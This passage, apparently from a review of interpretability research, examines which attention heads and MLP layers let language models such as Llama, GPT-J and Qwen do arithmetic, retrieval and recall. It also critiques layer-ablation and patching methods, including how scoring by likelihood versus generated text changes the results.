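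They also compared arithmetic with retrieval and recall. The retrieval questions had the form "Paul has 7 pens and 4 apples. How many apples does Paul have?", and the recall questions were about facts such as capital cities. The table shows the share of the total effect of GPT-J's MLP blocks, measured on a logarithmic scale, that came from the upper half of the layers at the last token.

| Task | Share from late MLP blocks at the last token |
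|---|---|
| Arithmetic, different results | 40.2% |
| Arithmetic, same result | 4.4% |
| Retrieving a number from the prompt | 8.7% |
| Recalling a fact | 4.2% |

Stolfo and colleagues compared retrieval, recall and arithmetic in one model with one method, which is rare. Their results support the view that arithmetic depends on later layers than the other two, but this evidence is about MLP blocks. They patched whole attention blocks, so they could not tell which heads transferred the numbers.

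### The heads that bring the numbers

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, looked for heads that affect arithmetic answers in LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. One head at a time, they replaced the output at the last token with the same head's output on a prompt without a calculation, such as "42 nothing 34 is equal to". Replacing the output of head 22 in layer 12 lowered the right answer's logit by 14 per cent. Fewer than 5 per cent of the heads had a sizeable effect, and these were mostly in layers 12 to 17.

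The attention patterns of these heads are consistent with them moving information about the numbers. Head 22 of layer 12 and head 11 of layer 13 attend mainly to the two numbers, while head 2 of layer 14 attends to the plus sign or the word "plus". Removing the most important heads cut accuracy by around 70 per cent, but removing random heads changed it by at most about 2 per cent.

When Zhang, Wan and colleagues replaced one head's output, they held all other heads fixed and let only the MLP blocks respond. A head in layer 5 that affects the answer only through a head in layer 13 would therefore show no effect. This may partly explain the lack of important heads before about layer 12.

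The MLP blocks showed the opposite pattern, with almost no effect before layer 17 and effects of around 10 per cent after it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues examined each block's output by comparing it with the unembedding vectors of the number tokens. For "4 + 3 =", the best matches were 3 and 4 in layers 17 and 19, 6 and 1 in layers 20 and 21, and 7 in several layers from 22 to 27. The researchers compare this to a computer adding in steps. That goes rather far for one example, since it isn't clear what 6 and 1 contribute to adding 4 and 3. But the general change from the operands to the answer also appears in averages over 1,000 prompts.

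Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, studied the older Llama-7B, which also has 32 layers. They set each of its 1,024 heads to zero in turn and tested the model on 1,600 two-digit problems. For 976 heads, accuracy fell by 2 points or less. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, after removing each of the three heads whose removal lowered it most.

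| Head removed | All | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 | 96.8 | 94.4 | 56.6 | 51.4 |
| Layer 17, head 22 | 53.4 | 42.9 | 72.3 | 50.5 | 48.2 |
| Layer 15, head 9 | 62.1 | 83.2 | 84.6 | 50.9 | 29.5 |
| Layer 14, head 19 | 62.7 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 51.3 | 13.8 |

These heads are clearly specialised, even by operation. Removing the head in layer 17 more than halves accuracy on addition but hardly affects division. No single head matters much for multiplication, which may rely on many heads or on none in particular.

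Yu and Ananiadou conclude that the heads store the parameters for memorised one-digit sums. They argue that a head can't be responsible only for carrying, because removing it hurts performance about equally on problems with and without carrying. But removing a head that only delivers the numbers would have the same effect, because both kinds of problem fail when a number is missing.

Their work on single MLP neurons fits delivery at least as well. For "3 + 5 =", the most important neurons were in layers 19, 25 and 28, and each pushes the output towards tokens such as "8" and "eight". Removing the head in layer 17 reduced the activation of the layer-28 neuron from 6.21 to 0.95. Across one-digit additions and subtractions, silencing the 99 most important neurons for each problem made every answer wrong. This result is a little circular, since they chose those neurons because they supported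 the answer. The reverse test is stronger evidence: silencing all the other neurons in layers 17 to 31 lowered accuracy by only 3.9 per cent.

Both studies also trained parts of their models, and the results show that the best place to train isn't a good guide to where a function sits. Yu and Ananiadou added a small trainable matrix to one attention layer of Llama-7B at a time. Layers 1 to 9 gave the best results, with about 90 per cent accuracy, and the gains shrank from layer 10 onwards, although the three most important heads are in layers 14 to 17. Zhang, Wan and colleagues trained only the 32 most important heads of LLaMA2-7B and raised its GSM8K score from 14.6 to 27.4 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent when they trained the whole model. Given Yu and Ananiadou's results, this improvement is weak evidence that mathematical ability resides in those heads.

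### A model with almost no attention

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied how little communication between tokens a model needs to do a sum. They used two techniques, mainly on Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers (numbered 0 to 31) and represents each number in their problems as a single token.

The first, context-aware mean ablation, makes tokens wait. It replaces a token's state after the first *L* layers with its average state over many problems that contain the same token in the same place:

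$$\tilde{x}_t^{(L)} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim P(x \mid x_t)}\left[m(x', t, L)\right]$$

Here *m(x', t, L)* is the state of token *t* after *L* layers when the model reads problem *x'*. In "36 + 62 =", the intervention replaces the state of "62" with its average over sums such as "5 + 62 =" and "81 + 62 =". The average still reflects that 62 is the second number in an addition but contains no information about 36.

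The other technique, attention-based peeking, blocks chosen connections in the attention pattern, for instance so that only the last token can attend to the others. Every token can still attend to itself and to the start-of-text marker, because blocking that marker ruins performance.

Mamidanna and colleagues found the longest possible waiting period, then the shortest possible communication period to follow it. For sums of three numbers, the waiting period could last from layer 0 through layer 14. The last token then needed to attend to the other tokens only in layers 15 and 16, and it needed no further information from them in later layers. The researchers call this reduced model All-for-One because all the other tokens supply information to one token, where the calculation takes place.

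The table shows the full model's accuracy and the reduced model's faithfulness, which is the share of the full model's correct answers that the reduced model also gets right. All figures are percentages.

| Problem | Llama-3-8B, full accuracy | Faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B, full accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| A + B − C | 93.2 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 97.4 |
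| A − B + C | 29.6 | 31.2 | 97.7 | 96.7 |
| A − B − C | 74.8 | 99.5 | 95.6 | 98.3 |
| A + B | 96.2 | 85.4 | 95.3 | 77.1 |
| A − B | 89.9 | 98.7 | 51.8 | 88.9 |
| A × B | 93.7 | 71.0 | 73.7 | 50.3 |
| A ÷ B | 96.6 | 88.7 | 81.4 | 77.9 |

The reduced model does very well on problems with three numbers. It does less well on sums like 36 + 62, where it misses about one in seven of the problems that the full Llama-3-8B gets right, and worst on multiplication in Llama-3.1-8B. The low figure for A − B + C in Llama-3-8B is not very informative, because the full model also gets most of those problems wrong.

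The full model may move the numbers before the waiting period ends, because the search finds only the *latest* point at which they can move. Mamidanna and colleagues therefore also blocked the last token's attention to the other tokens in the full model, one layer at a time. Blocking layer 15 caused a large drop on every task, and blocking layer 16 did so on all but two, so the full model depends on these layers as well. Four simpler ways of making tokens wait, such as copying their raw embeddings upwards, all reduced faithfulness to zero. The model therefore seems to need the early layers to identify the type of problem, even if it doesn't yet combine the numbers there.

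Few of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 are needed to add three numbers. The model still got 95.5 per cent of these sums right after the 59 least important heads were removed. Of the remaining five, head 21 of layer 16 attends to the first number, head 13 of layer 15 to the second and head 3 of layer 15 to the third. Removing these five one after another lowered accuracy to 0.5 per cent.

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found the same boundary with a different method. Yan gave Llama-3-8B sums with three-digit results and switched off all attention from a chosen layer to the top. In the numbering of *All for One*, switching it off from layer 16 upwards reduced accuracy to about zero, while doing so from layer 17 upwards left accuracy at 99.9 per cent or more, so no head in the top 15 layers is needed for these sums. Patching gave a matching result. Up to the boundary,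 replacing the states of the earlier tokens with those from another sum produced the other sum's answer. Beyond it, only the last token's state affected the answer.

Other models have a less sharp boundary. Mamidanna and colleagues had to allow communication in seven layers of Pythia-6.9B (layers 9 to 15) and eight of GPT-J (layers 9 to 16), and faithfulness on addition was still only 62.0 and 64.7 per cent. The GPT-J range largely overlaps with layers 11 to 18, which Stolfo and colleagues found by patching. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) also found that patching the attention output of certain single layers strongly changed the result in every model tested, including Llama 3 70B and Gemma 2 9B.

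### When the answer becomes readable

Early decoding, also known as the logit lens, multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix to see which token the model would produce if it stopped there. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, did this after every attention and MLP block of the 44-layer GPT-NeoX-20B.

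For larger sums, such as 306 + 136, the right answer emerged around layers 35 to 40 and became highly probable only in the last layer. For sums below 100, such as 36 + 62, the right answer appeared as early as layer 26 and became the top prediction around layers 32 to 34. The claim that answers appear only in the final layers therefore fits larger sums better than smaller ones.

The numbers often became the top prediction after an attention block, at around layer 21 on average, but never after an MLP block. This supports the view that attention blocks move the numbers and MLP blocks do the calculation. In 64 per cent of cases, only one of the two numbers became the top prediction. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model treats one number as something to transform and the other as an instruction for how to transform it. Another possible explanation is that attention also moves the second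 number, but in a form that the unembedding matrix cannot decode.

Their patching experiments make that explanation more plausible. With early decoding, the plus sign became readable at layer 37. But replacing the attention output at layer 14 with that from a subtraction lowered the probability of the right answer by more than 30 per cent, so the model was already using information about the operator at layer 14. Early decoding can thus place a step many layers later than it occurs.

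GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model, solved at most 8 per cent of the same problems. Its predictions after attention blocks and after MLP blocks looked very similar, and the numbers were readable after both. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that the model fails because these blocks don't divide the work. But the comparison covers only two models, which also differ in size and training, and the missing division could just as easily be a result of the failure. Stolfo and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing Pythia 2.8B before and after fine-tuning on three-number problems. Before fine-tuning, the model had no strong site in its middle-to-late MLP blocks. After fine-tuning had raised its accuracy to about 40 per cent, the site appeared, and the share of the effect from late MLP blocks at the last token rose from 13.5 to 24.7 per cent.

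Intermediate results show the same dependence on MLP blocks. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B on expressions with more than one operation. The result of the first operation became the top prediction at some layer in 2,799 of 4,401 prompts, always between layers 16 and 27 and always after an MLP block. The study also removed attention from one layer at a time. Removing it from layer 0 made 95.7 per cent of answers wrong, whereas removing it from a layer above 19 had little effect. The damage from layer 0 doesn't necessarily mean that the numbers move that early, because complete removal also destroys the general processing that context-aware mean ablation preserves.

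### Longer expressions and later heads

In larger expressions, the heads and MLP blocks are harder to separate by depth. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, studied expressions such as 9 − (3 + 4) in the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They estimated the effect of every connection between components, and the top 1 per cent of connections recovered 85 per cent of the full model's performance on average.

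They call a head "late" if its most important connection leads to an MLP block at the last token. The name refers to where the head's output goes, so it doesn't show that the head is in a late layer. Most of these heads are in layers 23 to 37, while the MLP blocks that make the right answer more likely at the last token are in layers 31 to 37. Some heads therefore bring numbers to the last token after calculation has begun.

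The model may work in steps. For (a − b) + (c − d), the intermediate results became readable at about layer 32 and the final result at about layer 36. Removing 32 heads that feed the MLP block in layer 36 cut the share of readable final results from 81 to 21 per cent but left the intermediate results intact. Removing 32 heads that feed the block in layer 33 reduced the share for both. The final result seems to depend on the intermediate ones, so the model may still need to fetch something after the first calculation.

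The important heads also depend on the operation. In this model, addition and subtraction share many of them, as do multiplication and division. For example, head 17 of layer 32 attends from the last token to the numbers in additions and subtractions, but its effect is zero or negative when the expression contains only multiplication and division. A single depth for the model's "arithmetic heads" would therefore average over sets of heads used for different operations.

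### Late calculation with heads in the middle

The studies find the same order of steps for a sum like 36 + 62. Early layers process each number at its own token. Heads in the middle layers then move the numbers to the last token, where MLP blocks in the middle and later layers produce the result. The table lists the layers, with relative depth in brackets.

| Source | Model | Heads or attention blocks that bring the numbers | Calculation by MLP blocks, or the answer becoming readable |
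|---|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues | GPT-J | 11 to 18 (0.39 to 0.64) | 19 to 20 (0.68 to 0.71) |
| Zhang, Wan and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B | 12 to 17 (0.38 to 0.53) | 17 to 28 (0.53 to 0.88) |
| Yu and Ananiadou | Llama-7B | 14 to 17 (0.44 to 0.53) | 19 to 28 (0.59 to 0.88) |
| Mamidanna and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 15 to 16 (0.47 to 0.50) | Readable from about 24 (0.75) |
| Baeumel and colleagues | GPT-NeoX-20B, larger sums | 12 to 19 (0.27 to 0.43) | Readable from 35 to 40 (0.80 to 0.91) |
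| Li, Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, longer expressions | 23 to 37 (0.48 to 0.77) | 31 to 37 (0.65 to 0.77) |

In Llama-3-8B, sums depend most clearly on attention heads in layers 15 and 16. These layers fall within the range of the top query-focused retrieval heads in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B (layers 13 to 20). This is a problem for the claim that arithmetic heads sit above retrieval heads. The overlap is not surprising, since heads that fetch numbers from the prompt are doing retrieval.

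Ma and colleagues' classifier places math heads more often in higher layers, which could still be correct because some late heads do carry the answer. Mamidanna and colleagues found two such heads in Llama-3-8B, head 3 of layer 26 and head 18 of layer 28, whose outputs consistently pointed towards the right result. Both attend mostly to the start-of-text marker rather than to the numbers.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tested whether the model needs these two heads. The right answer was among the top three tokens for the layer-28 head's output in 45.5 per cent of cases and for the layer-26 head's output in 39.4 per cent. Removing either head left accuracy at 100 per cent. A classifier could therefore identify late math heads that the model does not need. The MLP block in layer 31 gave the strongest signal of the answer of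 any single block, but was also redundant.

That can't be the whole explanation, because masking Ma and colleagues' math heads did lower accuracy on calculation in several models. Their 59 heads in Llama-3.1-8B may include some of the heads in layers 15 and 16 that bring the numbers, and comparing the two lists would show how much of the damage comes from those heads. The tasks also differ, since Yan's sums have a one-token answer, while Ma and colleagues let the model write whole phrases. Each new token may require the model to attend to the text again.

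At least one calculation involves important heads near the top of a model. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gave Gemma-2 9B examples in which every sum was one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3, so the model had to add one to each new answer. Patching pointed to three heads in layers 36 and 39 of 42, at relative depths of 0.86 to 0.93. A late position is reasonable because the model may already have worked out the ordinary sum before adding one. It isn't clear that these heads do the adding themselves. They may write an instruction to add one that later components, including MLP blocks, carry out.

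### Bare sums and word problems

Mamidanna and colleagues tested their reduced version of Llama-3-8B on the same additions in different wordings. It matched all of the full model's correct answers on "The sum of A and B is", but only 0.5 per cent of them on "John has A cookies. Jane has B cookies. Together they have" and 0.1 per cent on a short Python program. The full model got at least 99.8 per cent right on each wording, so the story didn't make the addition noticeably harder for it.

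They attribute the failure to missing components for understanding language and code, but understanding the story may not be the main obstacle. If they averaged over these prompts as they did over bare sums, only the numbers varied, so each token still carried the story's general meaning. But the reduced model can't pass a specific number between tokens in the early layers. Perhaps the full model first moves "36" to the word "cookies" and then from there to the last token. In that case, word problems would involve extra heads in earlier layers, but the addition would still happen in the same place.

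The heads used for bare sums also matter for word problems. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues removed the key heads they had identified from LLaMA2-7B, its accuracy on SVAMP, a set of short word problems, fell from 34.7 to 11.8 per cent. In one problem, Danny has 12 bottle caps and finds 53 more. The intact model correctly began its answer with a 6, but without these heads it began with a 5.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) searched for influential heads on 32 SVAMP problems by patching head outputs into runs where the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Most of the heads it lists are in layers 12 to 17, with a few as early as layer 5 and as late as layer 22. The lists vary a good deal from problem to problem.

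## Removing or patching whole layers

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so researchers can skip a whole layer and pass the stream unchanged to the next one. Skipping each layer in turn gives a depth profile, a curve of how much accuracy the model loses without each layer. The method doesn't need a classifier or a head score. But in a model like Llama-3.1-8B, it removes 32 heads and an MLP block at once, so a drop in accuracy shows only that something in the layer matters.

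### Profiles for retrieval and reasoning

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, made such profiles, mainly for Llama-3.1-8B and the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. They conclude that retrieval and knowledge depend on shallow layers, while reasoning depends on middle and deep layers.

In one retrieval test, the model receives a dictionary with entries such as "scallops:84" and has to return the value of one key. Removing one of the first few layers of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, but removing any later layer left accuracy nearly perfect. On GSM8K math problems, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 sharply lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy.

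| Task | Model | Scoring | Largest drop | Where accuracy drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B | Likelihood | 80 points | First few layers |
| Dictionary retrieval | LLaMA-1 7B | Likelihood | 60 points | First two layers; smaller drops in some middle layers |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | Llama-3.1-8B | Likelihood | 30 points | Early layers |
| MathQA (multiple-choice mathematics) | Llama-3.1-8B | Likelihood | 6 points | Early layers, continuing into the middle |
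| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | Generated text | Over 50 points | Layers 6, 23 and 35, among others |
| GSM8K, with written-out reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B | Generated text | 60 points or more | Shallow and middle layers |

These results are less consistent than the conclusion suggests. Layer 6 of Qwen3-8B is not deep, with a relative depth of 0.17. Song, Wang and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K was sensitive to middle and deep layers in one experiment, but to shallow and middle layers in another, where the prompt asked for written-out reasoning.

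The larger problem is that they scored every retrieval and knowledge task in the table by likelihood but GSM8K by generated text, so the contrast between shallow and deep layers might come from the scoring rather than from what the layers do. MathQA is the only mathematical task they scored by likelihood, and its profile has no late peak. This isn't decisive, because the model may solve so few of these problems without writing out the steps that its accuracy can't fall far.

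### One benchmark, two profiles

In likelihood scoring, a program compares the probabilities that the model gives to a fixed set of answers. If removing a layer lowers the right answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.4 and raises the most probable wrong answer's to 0.3, the model still scores as correct. In generation, the model has to write the answer itself, and one wrong token can make the answer wrong.

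Song, Wang and colleagues tested how the scoring method affects layer-removal results on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering school and university subjects. With two kinds of likelihood scoring, both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B lost accuracy mainly when the earliest layers were removed. With generated answers, accuracy also dropped substantially when middle or deeper layers were removed. Since changing the scoring changed the results for the same models and questions, a difference in depth between two tasks means little unless both are scored the same way.

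The test format also matters when individual heads are removed. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, removed the 20 heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for dictionary retrieval. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 54.9 to 47.3 per cent with likelihood scoring. It fell from 84.3 to 49.3 per cent on a conversational version of the same questions, for which the model had to write its answer. Bick and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the conversational format, which requires more retrieval because the relevant text is spread over several turns.

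*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) may explain why generation tests reveal the effect of late layers. Csordás and colleagues skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on computations in later layers, and even less on later tokens. But it changed the model's prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities of the next token.

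If this is right, removing a late layer will often leave the best of four options ranked first but sometimes change the exact token that the model generates. Generated answers would then depend on late layers whatever the task, so a lower GSM8K score after removing late layers wouldn't be evidence that reasoning happens in those layers.

### The ends of the stack

A large drop from removing the first layers is weak evidence about retrieval, because removing them damages almost everything. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, found that Qwen2.5-7B could not write coherent text without layer 1, and neither could Llama-3.1-8B without either of its first two layers. Their tests of separate components showed that the loss came mainly from the MLP blocks. The same is probably true of the dictionary task, since a model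 that can't process the words "scallops" and "84" can't retrieve one from the other. Removing the first layers also causes the largest drops on HellaSwag, which doesn't involve looking anything up.

The last layer, layer 35 in Qwen3-8B, is also a special case because no later layer can correct a fault in it. *Do All Individual Layers Help?* (2026) reports that in models that process images and text, intervening on the MLP block of an early layer or the final layer made performance collapse on every task tested.

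Song, Wang and colleagues nevertheless treat layer 35 as a site of reasoning. They removed its 32 heads one at a time. Most removals made little or no difference to GSM8K accuracy, but some lowered it by about 60 points. Heads that share keys and values had similar effects when removed, so the number of independent "reasoning heads" is probably smaller than the number whose removal lowered accuracy.

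The retrieval experiments used LLaMA-1 7B, where layers 8 and 10 had shown noticeable drops. Removing single heads in layer 8 lowered performance by at most 5 points, and the effects in layer 10 were smaller. These results don't establish that reasoning is much more concentrated than retrieval, because they compare the last layer of one model with an early-to-middle layer of another, and one experiment used generated text while the other used likelihood. The paper also reports no test of the layer-35 heads on a task without reasoning, so the model could need those heads to write any correct text.

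### Long answers multiply small faults

A GSM8K solution may contain dozens of tokens that have to be right. If removing a layer made the model get 2 per cent of such tokens wrong, its accuracy would fall by 2 points on a task with a one-token answer. But it would get only 36 per cent of solutions with 50 such tokens right if it never corrected itself.

The length of the answer seems to matter. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed the layers of Qwen3-8B that change the residual stream least. Accuracy on MMLU declined gradually, but on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems whose solutions run to thousands of tokens, it was close to zero after they removed 10 per cent of the layers. Another model, with a single layer removed, correctly found the prime 17 and then kept repeating "17 divides 83521-17".

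A drop in GSM8K score is weak evidence that the removed component does mathematics, because many kinds of damage lower the score. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) covers two models that combine attention with other ways of carrying information between tokens. Removing almost any group of components reduced their GSM8K scores to zero, while scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by less than 6 per cent in most conditions.

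Length can't explain all of the drops, though. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used 200 problems such as "(7 + 5) - 6" and checked only the first token of the answer. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy still dropped substantially when they removed layers near the middle, roughly where removing layers had hurt it on GSM8K. Removing layers there left its text largely intact, so repetitive or incoherent writing was not the cause. In one GSM8K solution, a model with a missing layer set up the problem correctly and then gave 32 × 6 as 364.

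This is better evidence about arithmetic than the GSM8K profiles, and it points to the middle of Llama rather than its upper layers. Nepal and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Shrestha and colleagues, located the drops more exactly. On GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of harder problems, the most important layers after the first few were 15 and 18 in Llama-3.1-8B (relative depths 0.47 and 0.56) and 23 in Qwen2.5-7B (0.82). The models lost 60 to 80 per cent of their accuracy without them. Asked how long it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes, Llama without layer 15 calculated the time per page as 20/8 = 4 minutes.

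They also removed the attention and MLP blocks separately. In layer 15 of Llama both blocks mattered, but in layer 18 almost all the damage came from losing the MLP block. This fits well with Mamidanna and colleagues' finding that attention in layers 15 and 16 of Llama-3-8B moves the numbers to the last token, where MLP blocks can then calculate with them. In layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B both blocks contributed, so their roles may be less distinct there.

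### Recall with generated answers

Nepal and colleagues also tested recall by generation, which makes the comparison with mathematics fairer. They asked the same models 1,000 TriviaQA questions without any supporting text. No layer was as critical as layers 15, 18 and 23 were for mathematics, and the largest drops were 10 to 30 per cent.

This suggests that recall depends less on any single layer than arithmetic does. It doesn't support the view, based largely on HellaSwag and likelihood scoring, that knowledge sits in shallow layers. The comparison isn't quite equal, though, because a trivia answer needs only a few words. It also counted as correct if the expected answer appeared anywhere in the response, so a model could make several mistakes and still be marked right.

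When Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from three models, scores on a summarisation benchmark stayed largely stable, except where the model's writing broke down in general. Summarising requires the model to write text based on the prompt, so generating text is not enough to cause the sharp drops found on mathematics and programming tasks. Because a summary has no single right answer, however, a slightly wrong word has little effect on the score.

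### Retrieval that the profile misses

Song, Wang and colleagues took their dictionary test from Bick and colleagues, who used it on the instruction-tuned version of the same model and found retrieval heads in the middle layers. With 20 pairs in the dictionary, Llama-3.1-8B answered 85.6 per cent of questions correctly. Removing head 22 of layer 16 reduced accuracy to 76 per cent, and removing head 24 of layer 17 reduced it to 62 per cent.

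Bick and colleagues describe a "gather" head that collects a passage's content at its last token, and an "aggregate" head in a later layer that retrieves the relevant information from these summaries. In a multiple-choice question, the gather head in layer 16 condenses each option into the line break after it, and the aggregate head in layer 17 attends from the end of the prompt to the line break after the correct option.

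Bick and colleagues found that removing one head in layer 17 lowered the score by over 20 points, yet Song, Wang and colleagues found that removing any single layer beyond the first few, including layer 17, had almost no effect. The difficulty of the task may explain the difference, since an easy task can hide the loss of an important head. The intact model was nearly perfect in the experiments of Song, Wang and colleagues, and Bick and colleagues found that the layer-17 head mattered more as the dictionary grew.

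Bick and colleagues saw clear effects of single heads with dictionaries of 20 to 30 pairs when the prompt ended directly after "is". When the prompt ended with an extra space, they needed much longer dictionaries to see similar effects. They suggest that the model spreads retrieval over more heads when the space is there. Both versions used likelihood scoring, so using the same scoring for every task would not be enough to make depth profiles comparable.

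Spare components can also make retrieval hard to locate. Bick and colleagues removed the top layers of Llama-3.1-8B, leaving layers 0 to 17. The shortened model still scored about 66 per cent on MMLU, although it averaged only 39 per cent on six tests of knowledge and common sense. They then kept just one head in each of layers 16 and 17, and the MMLU score held. Without either of these two heads, it fell to about 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing, while the average on the other six tests barely changed.

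Removing a single layer may reveal little, because other heads in the full model can do some of the same work. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports a similar dependence between layers, in which removing one makes another more or less important. A flat stretch in a depth profile therefore doesn't show that those layers have no part in the task.

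The retrieval heads also matter for mathematics. Removing 20 of them from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score from 27.3 to 9.4 per cent, while its average on the knowledge tests fell only from 68.5 to 64.8. In this model, looking up a value depends on heads in layers 16 and 17, and solving word problems depends on layers 15 and 18. Both sets of layers are in the middle of the model, so the profiles don't support placing one ability in shallow layers and the other in deep ones.

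### Distilled models

Song, Wang and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a distilled version, which was trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger and stronger reasoning model. The distilled version did better on GSM8K and was slightly less affected by the removal of deeper layers, but removing early or middle layers still harmed its performance. They conclude that distillation spreads reasoning more evenly over the layers.

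Removing single heads had little effect in the distilled model. The largest accuracy losses were about 3 points in layer 12, 1.5 in layer 18 and 0.8 in layer 30, and removing some heads in layer 18 raised accuracy slightly. The smallest of these effects could easily be chance. The results don't support the idea that reasoning heads are concentrated near the top, which the layer-35 result in Qwen3-8B might suggest.

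Song, Wang and colleagues also swapped parts between the two Llama models. Putting the base model's output projection into one layer of the distilled model lowered accuracy by up to 6 points in the early and middle layers and by less in the late ones. As they replaced more layers, accuracy first dropped by up to 40 points and then gradually approached the base model's. They take the first drop to mean that shallow layers are critical for the distilled model's reasoning. A mismatch between layers is at least as likely to explain it, because the remaining distilled layers were trained to work with a residual stream that the replacement layers don't produce.

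Training can evidently change how much damage removing a layer does, but there is less evidence that it changes which layers are important. Nepal and colleagues found the same critical layers in the base, instruction-tuned, distilled and reinforcement-learning versions of both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A distilled model may recover from more of its mistakes, since models trained to reason at length often check their own work. The damage would then vary less from layer to layer, even if every function stayed at the same depth.

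### Recall and reasoning in opposite directions

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* aims to damage either recall or reasoning without harming the other. Its five hypotheses are that layers specialise in recall or reasoning, that heads do, that neurons do, that the pattern holds across model families, and that disabling the components for one function spares the other.

The paper reports that the separation works in both directions. Disabling the "recall circuits" lowered recall accuracy by up to 15 per cent and left reasoning intact, while disabling the "reasoning circuits" lowered reasoning accuracy by a similar amount. These effects are small. The dataset has only 30 questions of each kind, so if the losses were measured on those questions, 15 per cent is four or five answers.

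The experiments are also narrower than the hypotheses. The paper's introduction describes using puzzles based on the International Linguistics Olympiad, and its abstract mentions both Qwen and LLaMA models. But the dataset consists of geography questions, and the only model tested was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the experiments don't test the hypothesis about model families.

The study classified the layers by comparing recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, using measures such as the size of the residual stream and how widely attention was spread. It classed 15 of the 28 layers as specialised for recall, 3 as specialised for reasoning and 10 as mixed. The three reasoning layers listed are 1, 2 and 18, although the text places reasoning in deeper layers. Layers 1 and 2 are near the bottom of the model, where damage tends to affect every task.

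The length of the questions may have influenced this classification. A typical recall question is "What is the capital of France?", which has six words. The matching reasoning question has 17 because it states two facts, that Paris is France's capital and that France is in Europe, before asking which continent Paris is in. Attention can spread over more tokens in a longer prompt, so some layers may have looked specialised because they responded to length.

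The reasoning question also contains its own answer, so a model can find "Europe" in the prompt without combining any facts, or it can recall where Paris is. The study may therefore have separated recall from retrieval rather than from reasoning. None of its questions involves arithmetic.

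## Tests that control for layer position

Skipping a whole layer can't separate a head's function from its position, and measuring single heads separates them only partly. A head's position affects how much it can add to the answer directly, how many later components depend on it and how large its output is. Any of these effects can make a set of heads look early or late, regardless of what the heads do.

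### Two equally useful heads

In a hypothetical 32-layer model, one head in layer 2 and another in the last layer each raise the right answer's logit by 1.0. The late head contributes the whole amount directly through the residual stream. The early head contributes only 0.1 directly, and later components that read its output add the other 0.9. Many other tasks depend on the early head, and the late head's output vector is four times as long as the early head's.

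| Measure | Early head | Late head | Status of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution to the answer | 0.1 | 1.0 | Follows from the definition |
| Loss on this task after removing the head | 1.0 | 1.0 | None in this example |
| Loss on an unrelated task | 0.8 | 0.0 | Documented for the first layers |
| Importance to a classifier early in its training | 1 | 16 | Inferred |

The factor of 16 comes from how a classifier learns under plain gradient descent, where each weight changes in proportion to the input it multiplies. If an input is four times as large, its weight grows four times as fast, and its contribution (weight times input) grows sixteen times as fast. Some training methods make step sizes more similar across weights, which would bring the ratio closer to four.

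The bias of direct contributions towards late layers can be inferred from the architecture without an experiment. Only one MLP block and the final normalisation come after a head in the last layer, so nearly all of that head's influence is direct. The bias doesn't always exclude early heads, since Gema and colleagues' logit-contribution score selected some in layer 0 of Gemma-3-12B.

The copy-paste score probably also favours late heads, but this is an inference, and nobody seems to have measured the size of the effect.

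### What ablation exaggerates and what it hides

*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, a 2026 study of memorised text, measured how many output tokens changed when a single head was removed. Removing a head from layer 0 changed about 15 per cent of tokens in OLMo 1B and about 5 per cent in the 7B version, so the problem may be smaller in larger models, which have more heads.

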